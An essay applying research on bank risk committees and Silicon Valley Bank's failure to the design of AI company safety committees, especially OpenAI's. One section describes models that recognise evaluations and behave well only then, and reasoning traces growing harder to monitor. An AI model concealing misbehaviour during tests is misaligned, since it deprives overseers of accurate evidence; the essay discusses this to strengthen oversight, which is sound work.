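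The crisis result is most reliable for large banks. Across the whole sample, it disappeared once the researchers controlled for property loans, mortgage securities and reliance on deposits, perhaps because experts tended to sit on the boards of banks with more property lending. But a separate test showed no link between expertise and property lending, so that explanation is doubtful.

The published paper rules out the possibility that its results arose because domineering chief executives had picked experts who would approve anything. This is more worrying for anyone designing a committee, because it suggests that capable directors looked at the risks and sincerely supported taking them.

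Still, these are correlations. Boards changed too little during the period for the researchers to compare each bank with itself over time, and a bank more willing to take risks may recruit more people from finance. Minton and colleagues conceded that such banks might have done even worse without their experts.

Studies of other banks have had conflicting results. In *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) examined 200 German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009 and found that those with more financial expertise on their boards took more risk and performed no better. They suspected that the entrepreneurs on the boards were overconfident. But Mateus found that, among 72 listed European banks, those with more banking experts among their supervisory directors did better in the crisis. Fernandes and Fich, who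 measured directors' years of banking experience, also got very different results from Minton and colleagues, who attributed this to differences in the banks, controls and definition of expertise.

### Why expertise cuts both ways

Stulz and colleagues linked risk expertise to fewer overdue loans, but the measures of risk expertise and financial expertise overlap too much to conclude that the first is good and the second bad. A former finance chief of another company, for example, counts as an expert in both.

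A better explanation is that expertise helps directors do what they already want. Experts can help a board that set up its committee out of caution to spot bad loans, but they can also help a board that wants growth to find profitable risks. This would explain why Stulz and colleagues found fewer overdue loans only at banks that had set up their committees voluntarily. Neither team measured what directors wanted, so this remains a guess, but it fits both sets of results.

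The shareholders of an AI company are in much the same position as the bank's shareholders in the example. If a model caused damage far greater than the company's value, they would lose at most their investment, and other people would bear the rest. A safety committee therefore needs members who can follow the evidence and who think it is their job to protect those people. But many of the people who understand the models best have spent years building them and would like to see them used.

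### Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had a risk committee with seven members. ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) took their names and backgrounds from the bank's last annual statement to shareholders:

- Beverly Kay Matthews, the board's chair and a former partner at the accounting firm Ernst & Young
- Mary Miller, a former under secretary of the US Treasury
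- Richard Daniels, the retired chief information officer of Kaiser Permanente, a health-care company
- Joel Friedman, who owned a consulting firm
- Éric Benhamou, Kate Mitchell and Garen Staglin, all venture capitalists or investors

Under the definition in the Minton study, the three investors would count as financial experts, and Matthews probably would too. The four would make up more than half the committee, about twice the average share of financial experts on bank boards in 2008. Yet the governance consultants Morrow Sodali found that the members had little or no experience of banking risk, and noted that many came from the same circles as the bank's clients. Thomas King, a former head of investment banking at Barclays, was on the board but not on the committee. Even his experience was in a different business, since the bank mostly took deposits from technology companies and lent to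 them.

The bank's mistake was a simple one. Deposits poured in during the technology boom, the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value:

Change in value (%) ≈ −duration × change in interest rates (percentage points)

A bond's duration is roughly the average number of years an investor waits to be paid. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity had a duration of 6.2 years at the end of 2022, so each one-percentage-point rise in interest rates cut their market value by about 6%. The Federal Reserve's percentages imply that the bank had about $91 billion of these bonds, so each such rise reduced their value by more than $5 billion. Accounting rules let the bank keep the bonds on its books at cost, so a director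 had to know to ask about the loss.

The bank did have a limit on this risk, and the Federal Reserve found in its 2023 review that it had been breaching the limit on and off since 2017. In April 2022 management dealt with the breach by changing its assumptions about the duration of deposits. A simplified version shows why that works on paper:

Loss from a one-point rise ≈ 1% × (asset duration × assets − deposit duration × deposits)

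If a bank has $100 of assets with a duration of four years and $90 of deposits with a duration of two, a one-point rise in interest rates costs it 1% × (400 − 180) = $2.20. If management assumes that depositors will leave their money for four years, the calculated loss falls by more than 80%, to 1% × (400 − 360) = $0.40, even though the bank has sold no bonds.

Around the same time, the bank removed hedges that would have protected it against rising interest rates. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals, and management switched to less demanding assumptions for those tests too. On March 9, 2023, depositors took out more than $40 billion.

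The chief risk officer had stepped down in April 2022, the month management changed the deposit model, so the committee lost the person best placed to explain the new assumption. Morrow Sodali calculated that the bank had no risk officer for nine of its last twelve months. The consultants also wrote that the bank never replaced her, but Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* reported a replacement almost a year later, which fits the nine-month figure better.

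The members' backgrounds do not fully explain the failure. The Federal Reserve found that management's updates did not properly highlight the shortage of ready money until November 2022, so directors were also poorly informed. Three of the bank's 12 directors had some banking experience, about the same proportion as Morrow Sodali found at six large North American banks that survived. Professional supervisors also made mistakes. They rated the bank's management satisfactory until 2021, and one of their standard measures made its deposits look stable.

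The committee had no member who would see a risk figure improve and ask whether the risk had changed or only the model used to calculate it. A former banker might have asked this, or a stubborn engineer with a good assistant.

### What a safety committee has to judge

Members of a safety committee don't need to run tests themselves, but they do need to know how a reassuring result can mislead them.

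A test of dangerous capabilities shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. They may have given it too little time, poor tools or too few attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then

Chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A low success rate in testing can make a model seem less dangerous than it is. A model that completes a hacking task 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the true figure may be lower, but a determined attacker will try more than once. A member should ask how many attempts the testers allowed, what tools the model had, and whether they also tested a version trained not to refuse.

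Safeguards raise a similar problem, because a lack of successful attacks can mean that nobody tried hard enough. If n independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/n. After 300 failed attempts, the rate could still be as high as 1%, so if the public made 100,000 similar attempts, up to about 1,000 could succeed. The formula also doesn't account for attackers copying whatever works.

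The hardest judgment is whether a model behaved well because it noticed that it was in a test. If a model misbehaves only when it does not notice, then

Measured rate of misbehavior = true rate × (1 − share of tests it notices)

Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real cases but recognizes nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. Testers would measure a rate of 1%. A committee member who sees that figure should ask how often the model recognized the test and how anyone knows.

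One way to assess a model's risks is to read the reasoning it writes down before it answers. That works only while the reasoning is readable and reflects what the model is doing. In a letter written after OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak and colleagues disclosed that Korbak had been investigating why this reasoning had become harder to monitor in Astra-class models. They also described Balesni as among the first to notice that models were becoming aware of tests. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI's committee can no longer call in two of the employees best able to explain these problems.

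### Who is on OpenAI's committee

OpenAI has published the backgrounds of its committee members, and the committee compares well with a bank's in technical knowledge. OpenAI describes Zico Kolter's research as mostly about AI safety and how well models withstand attack, including automated ways to test this. That background is close to ideal for judging safeguards. Paul Christiano's work on alignment and at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation is most useful for judging capability tests and whether a model's good behavior is genuine. Two of the five probable members have made careers in the technology they oversee, compared with one in seven outside directors at the median bank.

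The other three members have different expertise. OpenAI (2024) recruited Paul Nakasone for his cybersecurity experience, which is relevant to models that can hack and to protecting model weights. Adam D'Angelo, a chief executive, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer, may be good at spotting weak arguments, but nothing in Fortune's (2024) short descriptions of them suggests that they could check a test result themselves.

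The committee's clearest gap in expertise is biology. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's concerns include the design of biological weapons and effects on users' mental health, but no member has a published background in either. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician and former head of the Gates Foundation whom The Information listed among OpenAI's directors in mid-2026, may be able to help. Like King at Silicon Valley Bank, she seems to be on the board but not on the committee.

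If expertise mainly helps directors pursue their own aims, those aims deserve as much attention as their qualifications. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) was unusually open about his aims. He saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term and thought that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. A bank would rarely appoint someone with comparable published concerns about banking to its risk committee.

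### Members, staff or outside reviewers

Appointing more experts is the easiest remedy, and a committee probably needs at least two. If there is only one, the other members will tend to defer to that expert and will have nobody to tell them when the expert is wrong. But experts are scarce, and those willing to serve often have several other commitments. Mateus found that European banks with busier boards had worse share returns in the crisis. Most AI experts have also worked for one of the AI companies or hope to, and someone who left research five years ago may know less about current models than a junior employee. Even an excellent part-time member cannot read thousands of test transcripts before a launch.

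A handful of technical staff who work for the committee and have full access to the models could repeat the most important tests, look at the raw results, and tell members when a number had improved only because somebody changed the method. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about Kolter's committee, particularly if it "is actually able to hire staff".

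A company that spends billions on computing could afford six people at $1 million each, or $6 million a year. The bigger problem is that the staff would take up researchers' time, repeat some of their work, and perhaps make them more guarded. The staff might also drift towards the company's view after a few years of working alongside its researchers, especially if they hope to join the research teams later. Fixed terms and a budget that management cannot cut would help. No bank study has tested such a team, so the case for it comes from the nature of the work and from failures like Silicon Valley Bank's.

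Outside reviewers can supply knowledge that a company needs only occasionally, such as expertise in biological weapons. They have also seen other companies' models and can tell the committee whether a test is unusually weak. But they need time to learn how the company works, they raise the risk of leaks, and they see only what the company gives them. A review that starts when the test results arrive may not finish before the planned launch.

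It also matters who hires the reviewers. Semafor reported that around the time Silicon Valley Bank's risk officer left, the bank paid a consultant for a report that judged its deposits safer. A safety committee that wants an honest second opinion should choose the reviewers, write their questions and pay them from its own budget.

If a company will pay for only one of the three remedies, it should pay for the staff. Good staff can help part-time members learn which questions to ask, choose reviewers, and understand the reviewers' reports. An expert member without staff still has to take management's word for most of the answers.

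## Independence from management and from shareholders

A committee member who understands a warning may still choose not to act on it, because delaying a release disappoints the chief executive, who wants to launch the product, and the shareholders, who want the income. A director is independent of management if no job, contract, family tie or gratitude makes it hard to oppose the executives, and independent of shareholders if they do not gain when the company profits from taking a risk.

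A director can be independent of management but not of shareholders, or the reverse. A venture capitalist with a large stake in an AI company might be willing to dismiss its chief executive but still oppose every delay. A retired employee who has sold all their shares has no stake in the profits but may find it hard to vote against an old friend in management.

### What the formal test checks

Stock exchanges define independence in the first sense. On the New York Stock Exchange, a board must decide that a director has no material relationship with the company before calling that director independent. Some facts rule a director out automatically. These include:

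- working for the company in the past three years, or having a close relative who was an executive officer there in that time
- receiving more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of the past three years, apart from directors' fees and pensions
- working for a firm whose yearly business with the company exceeds $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater

Owning shares, even a lot of them, does not by itself disqualify anyone, because the exchange is concerned with independence from management.

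The Federal Reserve largely borrowed this approach for the chairs of bank risk committees. As Wishnick points out, its rules don't require any director to be independent of shareholders' appetite for risk. Senator Schumer's original proposal was part of a bill to protect shareholders, and it put the Securities and Exchange Commission in charge. Congress mostly followed a rival proposal by Senator Christopher Dodd, which aimed to protect the financial system. It is odd, then, that the Federal Reserve gave the committees a definition of independence designed to protect shareholders.

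The test also allows many ties to management. A director can pass it while being the chief executive's friend, socializing with the same people, or hoping for an invitation to another board. A consultant who earns $100,000 a year from the company also passes, as does a former executive who left four years ago.

### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

A simple way to look for loyalty to a chief executive is to ask who was on the board first. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, defined co-option as

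Co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

Suppose a board consists of the chief executive and eight outsiders, five of whom joined after the chief executive took over. By the usual measure, 89% of the board (8/9) is independent. But the five later arrivals count as co-opted, which makes co-option 56% (5/9), and only 33% of the board (3/9) is both independent and longer-serving than the chief executive.

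Coles and colleagues found that as co-option rises, a chief executive's job depends less on the company's performance. The chief executive's pay rises without a closer link to results, and the company invests more. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive better explained how well a board monitored management than the share of all independent directors did. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* (Hasan and Miah, 2024), a review of the later literature, also describes co-option as a better guide to directors' impartiality than the traditional measures.

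The number of co-opted directors at American companies has risen since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, according to *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Companies can therefore meet stricter independence rules while their boards fill up with people who owe their seats to current management.

The measure is crude, however. A successful chief executive tends to outlast the original directors, so high co-option may partly reflect success. The measure also depends only on when a director joined, not on who wanted them there, so a director whom a regulator or a dissatisfied investor forced on the company counts as co-opted just as much as a friend of the chief executive.

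### What independent boards did in the financial crisis

*Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) covers 296 banks, brokers and insurers in 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets. It counts every director who was not a full-time employee as independent, which is looser than the exchange's test. On average, 82% of directors qualified.

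In one study, the average firm's shares returned −29% between January 2007 and September 2008. After adjustment for size, debt, 2006 returns, industry and country, having ten percentage points more independent directors on the board was associated with a return about four points lower.

Board independence had no reliable link with a firm's estimated chance of default at the end of 2006 or with the volatility of its shares over the previous three years. The data therefore did not support the idea that independent directors had urged managers to take more risk before the crisis.

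Erkens and colleagues found a better explanation in what the firms did once the crisis began. Fifty-seven of them sold new shares to strengthen their finances, raising 2% of their assets on average, and firms with more independent boards raised more. Around the announcements, these firms' shares fell by about 2.3% relative to the world market. Their creditors became slightly safer, as the yearly cost of insuring the firms' debt against default fell by about 0.04 percentage points relative to other firms.

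For example, a hypothetical bank owes $95 million, and its assets will be worth either $110 million or $80 million, with equal probability. It sells $10 million of new shares at a fair price and keeps the money in cash.

| Average value, in millions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Creditors | $87.5 | $92.5 |
| Existing shareholders | $7.5 | $2.5 |
| New shareholders | – | $10 |

Selling the shares moves $5 million from the existing shareholders to the creditors, because most of the new cash is useful only if the assets do badly, and in that case the creditors get it. A director who cared only about existing shareholders would vote against the sale.

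When the researchers left out the 57 firms that had raised money, the link between independence and poor returns shrank by almost three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Among firms whose shares had done equally badly beforehand, those that raised more money were somewhat less likely to disappear from the stock market during the crisis, though this result is only marginally significant. Their shares did no better afterward, up to the end of 2009.

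This is more encouraging for safety committees than the main result. Independent directors seem to have supported a step that hurt shareholders but protected other people, as delaying a release often would. But the directors may have been responding to pressure from bank supervisors, and excluding firms based on what they did in the crisis can bias the result. The timing is also discouraging, because these boards acted after the losses had begun and had not made their firms noticeably safer before then.

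The same study also found that firms with more of their shares held by professional investors, such as mutual funds and pension plans, took more risk before the crisis and had worse returns during it.

### Boards that shareholders liked

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, studied 164 banks from 32 countries, each with more than $50 billion in assets, from July 2007 to December 2008. They scored each board on how "shareholder-friendly" it was, using an index of features that investors usually regard as good governance. Todesco, in *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis*, lists independence, committee make-up, board size and transparency among these features.

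The average bank's shares lost 52% in the crisis, and banks with more shareholder-friendly boards generally lost more. Investors had not expected this. The quarter of banks that performed worst in the crisis lost 85% after gaining 39% in 2006, while the quarter that performed best lost 15% after gaining only 26%.

Beltratti and Stulz suggested in an earlier draft covering 98 banks, *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?* (2009), that boards had pushed banks to make shareholders richer, and that the banks took risks that looked worthwhile at the time. They do not conclude that good governance is harmful. The published article, *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), reports that banks with shareholder-friendly boards were not less risky beforehand and cut their lending more during the crisis. In slides from the same year, Stulz (2012) added that these banks had been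 closer to default in 2006, and that he saw no theoretical reason to expect better-governed banks to take less risk.

Erkens and colleagues found no such link for independence alone. Both results can be right, because the index covers much more than independence. Some of the losses that Beltratti and Stulz found could also have come from selling new shares in the crisis. In their 2009 draft, they offer a similar explanation for why banks with powerful supervisors had worse returns. The supervisors may have made the banks raise money at shareholders' expense.

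A safety committee can expect "good governance" in the investor's sense to offer little protection against risks that investors want to take. An AI company could have a board that wins awards from shareholder groups and still release models too early.

### When shareholders want the gamble

Directors who serve shareholders faithfully may want more risk than the public does. Wishnick gives two reasons besides deposit insurance: a run on one bank can spread to others, and the Federal Reserve often lends to large banks in trouble, so their shareholders do not bear the full losses from a mistake.

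The conflict gets worse as a bank approaches failure. Its shareholders have little left to lose, so a bet that loses money on average can still be attractive if it offers some chance of recovery. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

Wishnick argues that this is what happened at Silicon Valley Bank. In 2022 its risk committee approved removing the bank's protection against rising interest rates, which also helped the bank meet Wall Street's profit forecasts. Late that year, after a poor earnings report cut the share price by 30%, the committee allowed the bank to transfer $294 million to its parent company. The transfer was meant to support the share price and make room for dividends or share buybacks. The bank failed about three months later. The committee was active in 2022, meeting far more often than most.

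This account relies partly on a lawsuit by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American deposits, and a plaintiff naturally presents events in the worst light. The members may also have misunderstood the danger or trusted management too much. But shareholders' interests would explain why the committee still approved, even though it was attentive and most of its members had no obvious tie to management.

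There is a good reply to all this. A director who presides over a disaster may lose their reputation, their other board seats and perhaps a lawsuit. Shareholders also lose the company's future profits if it fails. In the earlier example of a bank owing $90 million, safe loans left the shareholders with $10 million, while risky loans left them with $17.5 million on average but ruined the bank half the time. If survival is worth a further F million in future profits, shareholders prefer the safe loans when

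10 + F > 17.5 + 0.5F, or F > 15

An established bank with good prospects would easily pass that mark, and so might a leading AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. This reply also fits the evidence from the crisis, since independent directors supported share sales that hurt existing shareholders.

Concern for long-term shareholder value gives a company some reason to delay a dangerous release, but may not give it enough. Suppose that releasing a model now, instead of fixing it first, earns a company an extra $2 billion and carries a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe. If the company is worth $1 trillion and a catastrophe would destroy it, shareholders' expected loss is $1 billion, which is less than the gain, so they favor the release. If the catastrophe would also do $5 trillion of damage to everyone else, the total expected loss is $6 billion, and the company should wait. Shareholders'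 expected loss will be far below the total whenever the possible damage is much larger than the company's value.

Competition can widen the gap. If directors think a rival will take their customers during a delay, protecting the company's future becomes a reason to release the model. This is somewhat like gambling for resurrection, in which a failing company takes large risks to survive, but it can happen even when the company is doing very well.

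### Charters, pay and liability

In the *Arizona Law Review*, Wishnick looks for ways to make bank risk committees serve the public within existing law, starting with their charters. The charter of U.S. Bancorp's committee directs it to challenge management's decisions and, when necessary, oppose them if they could endanger the bank. Wishnick would have the Federal Reserve require every charter to put the bank's safety first, "including when so doing may diverge from the interests of shareholders". The committee could also be required to approve the bank's risk limits and dividend policy, and to report serious concerns to supervisors.

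This wording in the charter would make it harder for colleagues to answer an objection by saying that the committee's job is to maximize profits, though it cannot give anyone the courage to object.

Directors' pay currently pulls the other way. The table shows Wishnick's figures for four banks in 2023. The extra amounts are in cash.

| Bank | Basic pay in cash | Basic pay in shares | Extra for a risk committee member | Extra for its chair |
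|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | $100,000 | $250,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| Bank of America | $120,000 | $270,000 | None | $40,000 |
| Citigroup | $75,000 | $150,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Goldman Sachs | $100,000 | $350,000 | None | $25,000 |

Every bank in the sample gave risk committee members extra cash, but otherwise paid them the same mix of cash and shares as other directors. At Goldman Sachs, shares made up 78% of basic pay. Committee members, whose job is to restrain risk, therefore had the same financial interest in it as the other directors.

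Wishnick discusses several alternatives that other scholars first proposed for bank executives. A bank could make directors keep their shares for some years after they leave, so that they do not profit from a short-lived boom. It could pay them partly in subordinated debt, which is worth little if the bank fails and gains nothing from very high profits. Or it could pay them in fewer shares and recover some of the money if the bank later gets into trouble.

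Paying safety committee members in subordinated debt, or making them hold shares for longer, gives them a reason to prevent the company's failure, but a model could harm the public badly without bankrupting its developer. The simplest answer is to pay members a fixed amount in cash and forbid them to own shares in the company, its main investors or its competitors. Shares in a competitor would give a member a reason to delay good models. Fixed pay would not reward courage, but a bonus for each delay would be worse because it would give members a reason to invent problems.

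Wishnick also wants the Federal Reserve to hold individual directors liable when they knowingly let managers gamble in a bank's final months. Since writing its rules, the Federal Reserve has taken action over failures in committees' oversight of financial risk at Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and UBS, which had bought Credit Suisse, but it took none against Silicon Valley Bank or its directors.

Wishnick acknowledges that good candidates may refuse a job that could ruin them, and that managers may tell directors less if directors have to report concerns to the government. Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards predicts that managers will share less with any board that becomes more threatening. An AI company would also struggle to recruit committee members if they could lose their savings for honestly misreading a difficult test, so they should probably be liable only if they knowingly ignore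 a serious warning.

None of these changes has been studied in banks as the Dodd-Frank mandate has. The case for paying directors in cash seems the strongest, mainly because it costs so little. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can easily pay a director $250,000 in cash instead of in shares.

### Who can remove a member

A director may pass every formal test of independence and still be removable by the chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls most of its shareholder votes, so he can in effect elect or remove every director. Even if Meta formed a safety committee entirely of directors who count as independent under exchange rules, its members would still depend on him for their seats. A bylaw that barred him from removing them without cause, and that he could not easily change, would protect their independence more than further background checks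 would.

Altman does not have that power at OpenAI, but he sits on the Foundation board, which the safety committee belongs to. The next table shows whether each of the committee's five probable members joined the board before Altman became chief executive in 2019, and whether they also vote on the board of OpenAI Group, the commercial company.

| Member | Joined OpenAI's board | Before Altman became chief executive? | Votes on the Group's board? |
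|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Yes | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | No | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | No | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | No | No |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | No | No |

Four of the five members count as co-opted, and three of the five help run the business whose releases they may have to stop. No member passes both tests. D'Angelo, who voted to remove Altman in 2023, comes closest to being independent of him. But D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, an app that sells access to AI models, including OpenAI's, so an exchange would consider how much Quora pays OpenAI.

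Counting the members who joined after the chief executive took charge is a limited test of independence. Christiano joined seven years after Altman took charge, but he has published doubts about OpenAI's approach to risk, so it would be strange to treat him as loyal to Altman. The overlap with the commercial board is probably a more serious concern. Directors who have just approved a sales forecast based on a spring launch will find it awkward to vote against the launch in March.

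OpenAI could easily make the committee more independent by excluding Altman from votes on its membership and allowing members to be removed only for a stated reason. It could also require that a majority of the committee have no vote on the Group's board. Replacing one of the other three members with someone who, like Kolter and Christiano, has no vote on that board would meet this requirement.

### What a stock market listing would change

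OpenAI may go public. According to Constantin's summary of a disputed Financial Times report, the changes to the company's preparedness work were part of "streamlining" before an initial public offering.

If OpenAI Group went public, the stock exchange's rules on director independence would apply to it, though perhaps not all of them. American exchanges exempt a company from having a majority of independent directors if a single owner controls more than half the votes for its board. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors, so the Group would probably qualify.

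If an AI company went public, professional investors would probably own more of its shares, and Erkens and colleagues linked such ownership to greater risk. Their study covered financial firms in one unusual period, so it is only weak evidence about AI companies. The ordinary pressures of a listed company are easier to predict. Analysts would forecast revenue every quarter, a delayed model could lower the share price the same afternoon, and the company might start paying directors partly in shares, as large banks do.

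A stock market listing would also help in some ways. The company would have to disclose what it pays its directors and how many shares they own. Shareholders could sue if it hid a serious safety problem from them, which would give directors a selfish reason to ask about such problems. But those lawsuits would protect investors from losses and do little for people outside the company who were harmed by a model if the harm didn't lower the share price.

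### Whether a foundation or trust can supply the missing independence

OpenAI goes further than most banks in specifying whose interests directors must serve. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general secured in October 2025, the Group's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. Wishnick wants a similar clause in bank charters. But the mission is to ensure that very capable AI benefits all of humanity, so a director who favors a release can always argue that humanity would benefit from having the model sooner.

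The Foundation also has a stronger interest in profit than an ordinary charity would. Its 26% stake in the Group was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, so a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would have cost the Foundation $1.3 billion. It also holds a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. That right pays off only if the company does extraordinarily well, so it rewards risk much as the bank shareholder's position does. Even directors who own no shares can see that the Foundation's grants depend on the company's success.

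A catastrophe would destroy much of the Foundation's wealth, and a foundation can plan further ahead than a hedge fund can. The Foundation would be more independent if it gradually sold most of its shares and kept its special voting rights, because it could then stop the company without depending so heavily on its profits. It might reasonably reply that selling early would give up money it could spend on good causes, but wanting that money could also make it reluctant to stop the company.

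Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closer to independence from shareholders, because its trustees have no financial stake in the company. But the trustees only elect directors, and being elected by them doesn't prevent a director from owning shares. A safety committee at Anthropic would benefit fully from the trust only if its members were directors whom the trustees had chosen and could protect from removal, and the company paid them in cash rather than shares.

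## Voting rules, deadlines and overrides

A safety committee whose members understand the danger and are free to act can still fail to delay a release. They may be one vote short, hear about the launch too late, or rely on a rule that management then changes.

OpenAI's published documents do not specify whether its committee can only veto releases or must consent to each one. This determines whether a release can go ahead when members are split, absent or still waiting for an answer.

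### Who wins a tie

The following example is illustrative. A committee has four members. Each favors delaying a particular model with probability 0.4, independently of the others, and the committee needs three votes to act. The chance that exactly k members favor a delay is

P(k) = (ways to choose k of the 4 members) × 0.4^k × 0.6^(4 − k)

For example, there are six ways to choose two of four members, so the chance of a 2–2 split is 6 × 0.16 × 0.36 = 0.3456.

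| Members who favor a delay | Probability | Veto rule | Consent rule | Any one member can pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1296 | Release | Release | Release |
| 1 | 0.3456 | Release | Release | Delay |
| 2 | 0.3456 | Release | Delay | Delay |
| 3 | 0.1536 | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| 4 | 0.0256 | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| **Chance of a delay** | | **18%** | **52%** | **87%** |

Under the veto rule, a delay requires at least three members to favor it, which has a probability of 0.1536 + 0.0256 = 0.1792. Under the consent rule, the release needs three approvals, so two members who favor a delay can block it, and the probability rises to 0.1792 + 0.3456 = 0.5248. If any one member can pause the release, it goes ahead only when all four approve, so the probability of a delay is 1 − 0.6^4 = 0.8704.

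The members hold the same opinions in all three cases. The entire gap between 18% and 52% comes from 2–2 splits, which end in a release under the veto rule and a delay under the consent rule.

OpenAI's committee probably has five members, so a full vote cannot tie. If each member again favors delay with probability 0.4 and a simple majority decides, the chance of delay is 32% under both rules. If one member is absent and the committee still needs three votes, the chances go back to 18% under the veto rule and 52% under the consent rule. If the committee never meets, the release always goes ahead under the veto rule and is always held back under the consent rule. For a committee of five, the choice of rule therefore matters mostly when a member is missing or undecided.

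### When members think alike

Real members would not decide independently, because they would read the same papers and hear the same presentation. If all four members in the example always agreed, every voting rule would delay the release 40% of the time.

In an intermediate case, the members all adopt the same view half the time and decide independently the other half. The chance of a delay is then 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 29% under the veto rule, 46% under the consent rule, and 64% if one member can pause the release. A strict rule is therefore most useful when at least one member has another source of information, such as the committee's own staff.

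A consent rule would probably also lead members to ask harder questions, because they would have to put their names to a release and could not let it through by saying nothing. Management would take much more interest in who joins the committee if a single member could stop a launch.

### The price of needless delays

So far the example has counted every delay as a success. Suppose instead that 10 of every 100 models should wait and 90 are ready. Each member favors a delay with probability 0.4 if the model should wait and 0.1 if it is ready. With independent votes, the results are:

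| Rule | Needed delays, out of 10 | Needless delays, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Consent rule | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Any one member can pause | 8.7 | 31.0 |

Moving from the veto rule to the consent rule adds about 3.5 needed delays and 4.4 needless ones. That is worthwhile if releasing an unready model does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as holding back a good one. Letting any one member pause a release adds another 3.5 needed delays but 26 more needless ones, so releasing an unready model would have to do at least 7.6 times as much harm as holding back a good one to justify that change.

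For a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, the true ratio is surely far higher than 7.6. But a company that had to postpone a third of its good models would soon change the rule. A reasonable compromise is to let any member pause a release for a week, and then have the whole committee vote under a consent rule. A false alarm then delays a release by at most a week, unless the member who raised it persuades a colleague.

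### What a binding vote does to information

Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards suggests that a committee with more power may learn less, and some evidence is consistent with this. In *Death by committee?*, Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2021) studied the boards of companies in general, not banks specifically. Between 1996 and 2010, the share of all director meetings held by committees made up entirely of outside directors rose from 25% to 45%.

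The theory behind the study distinguishes the right to decide from actual influence over a decision. An executive who votes on a committee has good reason to tell it what they know. A non-voting guest can affect the result only through what they tell the members, so they may benefit from leaving things out.

Adams and colleagues looked for signs of this in directors' own investments. At companies where outsider-only committees held more of the meetings, the stock market reacted less favorably when outside directors bought company shares, and those purchases performed worse afterward. This suggests that the directors knew less about their own companies.

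Their decisions looked worse too. When the share of meetings held by these committees was one standard deviation higher, the market reaction to the company's acquisition announcements was 0.72% weaker. Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, was also lower when committees had more authority. An increase in authority as large as the one that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 was associated with a 2.49% fall in q when authority was measured by meetings, but only a 0.45% fall when it was measured by the committees' stated responsibilities.

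Like the study by Duchin and colleagues, this one measured value to shareholders, not safety. Adams and colleagues warn against drawing policy advice from the results, and suggest that regulators may have to accept lower company values to get fewer corporate failures. The evidence on share purchases is more worrying for a safety committee, because it concerns what directors know.

Giving an executive a vote, as the theory suggests, would make the committee less likely to delay a release. Suppose the four-member committee adds a chief executive who always favors release, and three approvals are still enough. The release then needs approval from only two of the four outsiders, and the chance of a delay under the consent rule falls from 52% to 18%. It would be better to keep executives as non-voting guests and give the committee its own staff, who can check what the guests leave out.

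### Notice, meetings and launch dates

When OpenAI reorganized its safety committee in September 2024, it said that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. It set no minimum time between the briefing and the launch, and it did not say who could call a meeting. A committee that hears the results the day before a launch is much less likely to use its power to delay than one that hears them a month ahead, even though both have the same formal power.

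A launch deadline can reduce the time available for safety testing. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to finish testing GPT-4o in about a week to meet a May launch date. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

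By announcing a release date early, management can also shift the committee's vote toward release, even unintentionally, because the announcement makes delay more expensive. Suppose a member thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a flaw that would do $2 billion of damage, and that another month of work would fix it. The expected benefit of waiting is 0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million. If a month's delay would cost $60 million before the announcement, the member should vote to wait. Once the company has bought advertising and made promises to customers, the same delay might cost $150 million, and the member should vote for release even though the evidence about the flaw hasn't changed.

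The simplest remedy is to bar management from announcing a release date before the committee has voted. If that is impractical, management should at least announce the date as subject to the committee's approval and make sure that customer contracts allow for a delay.

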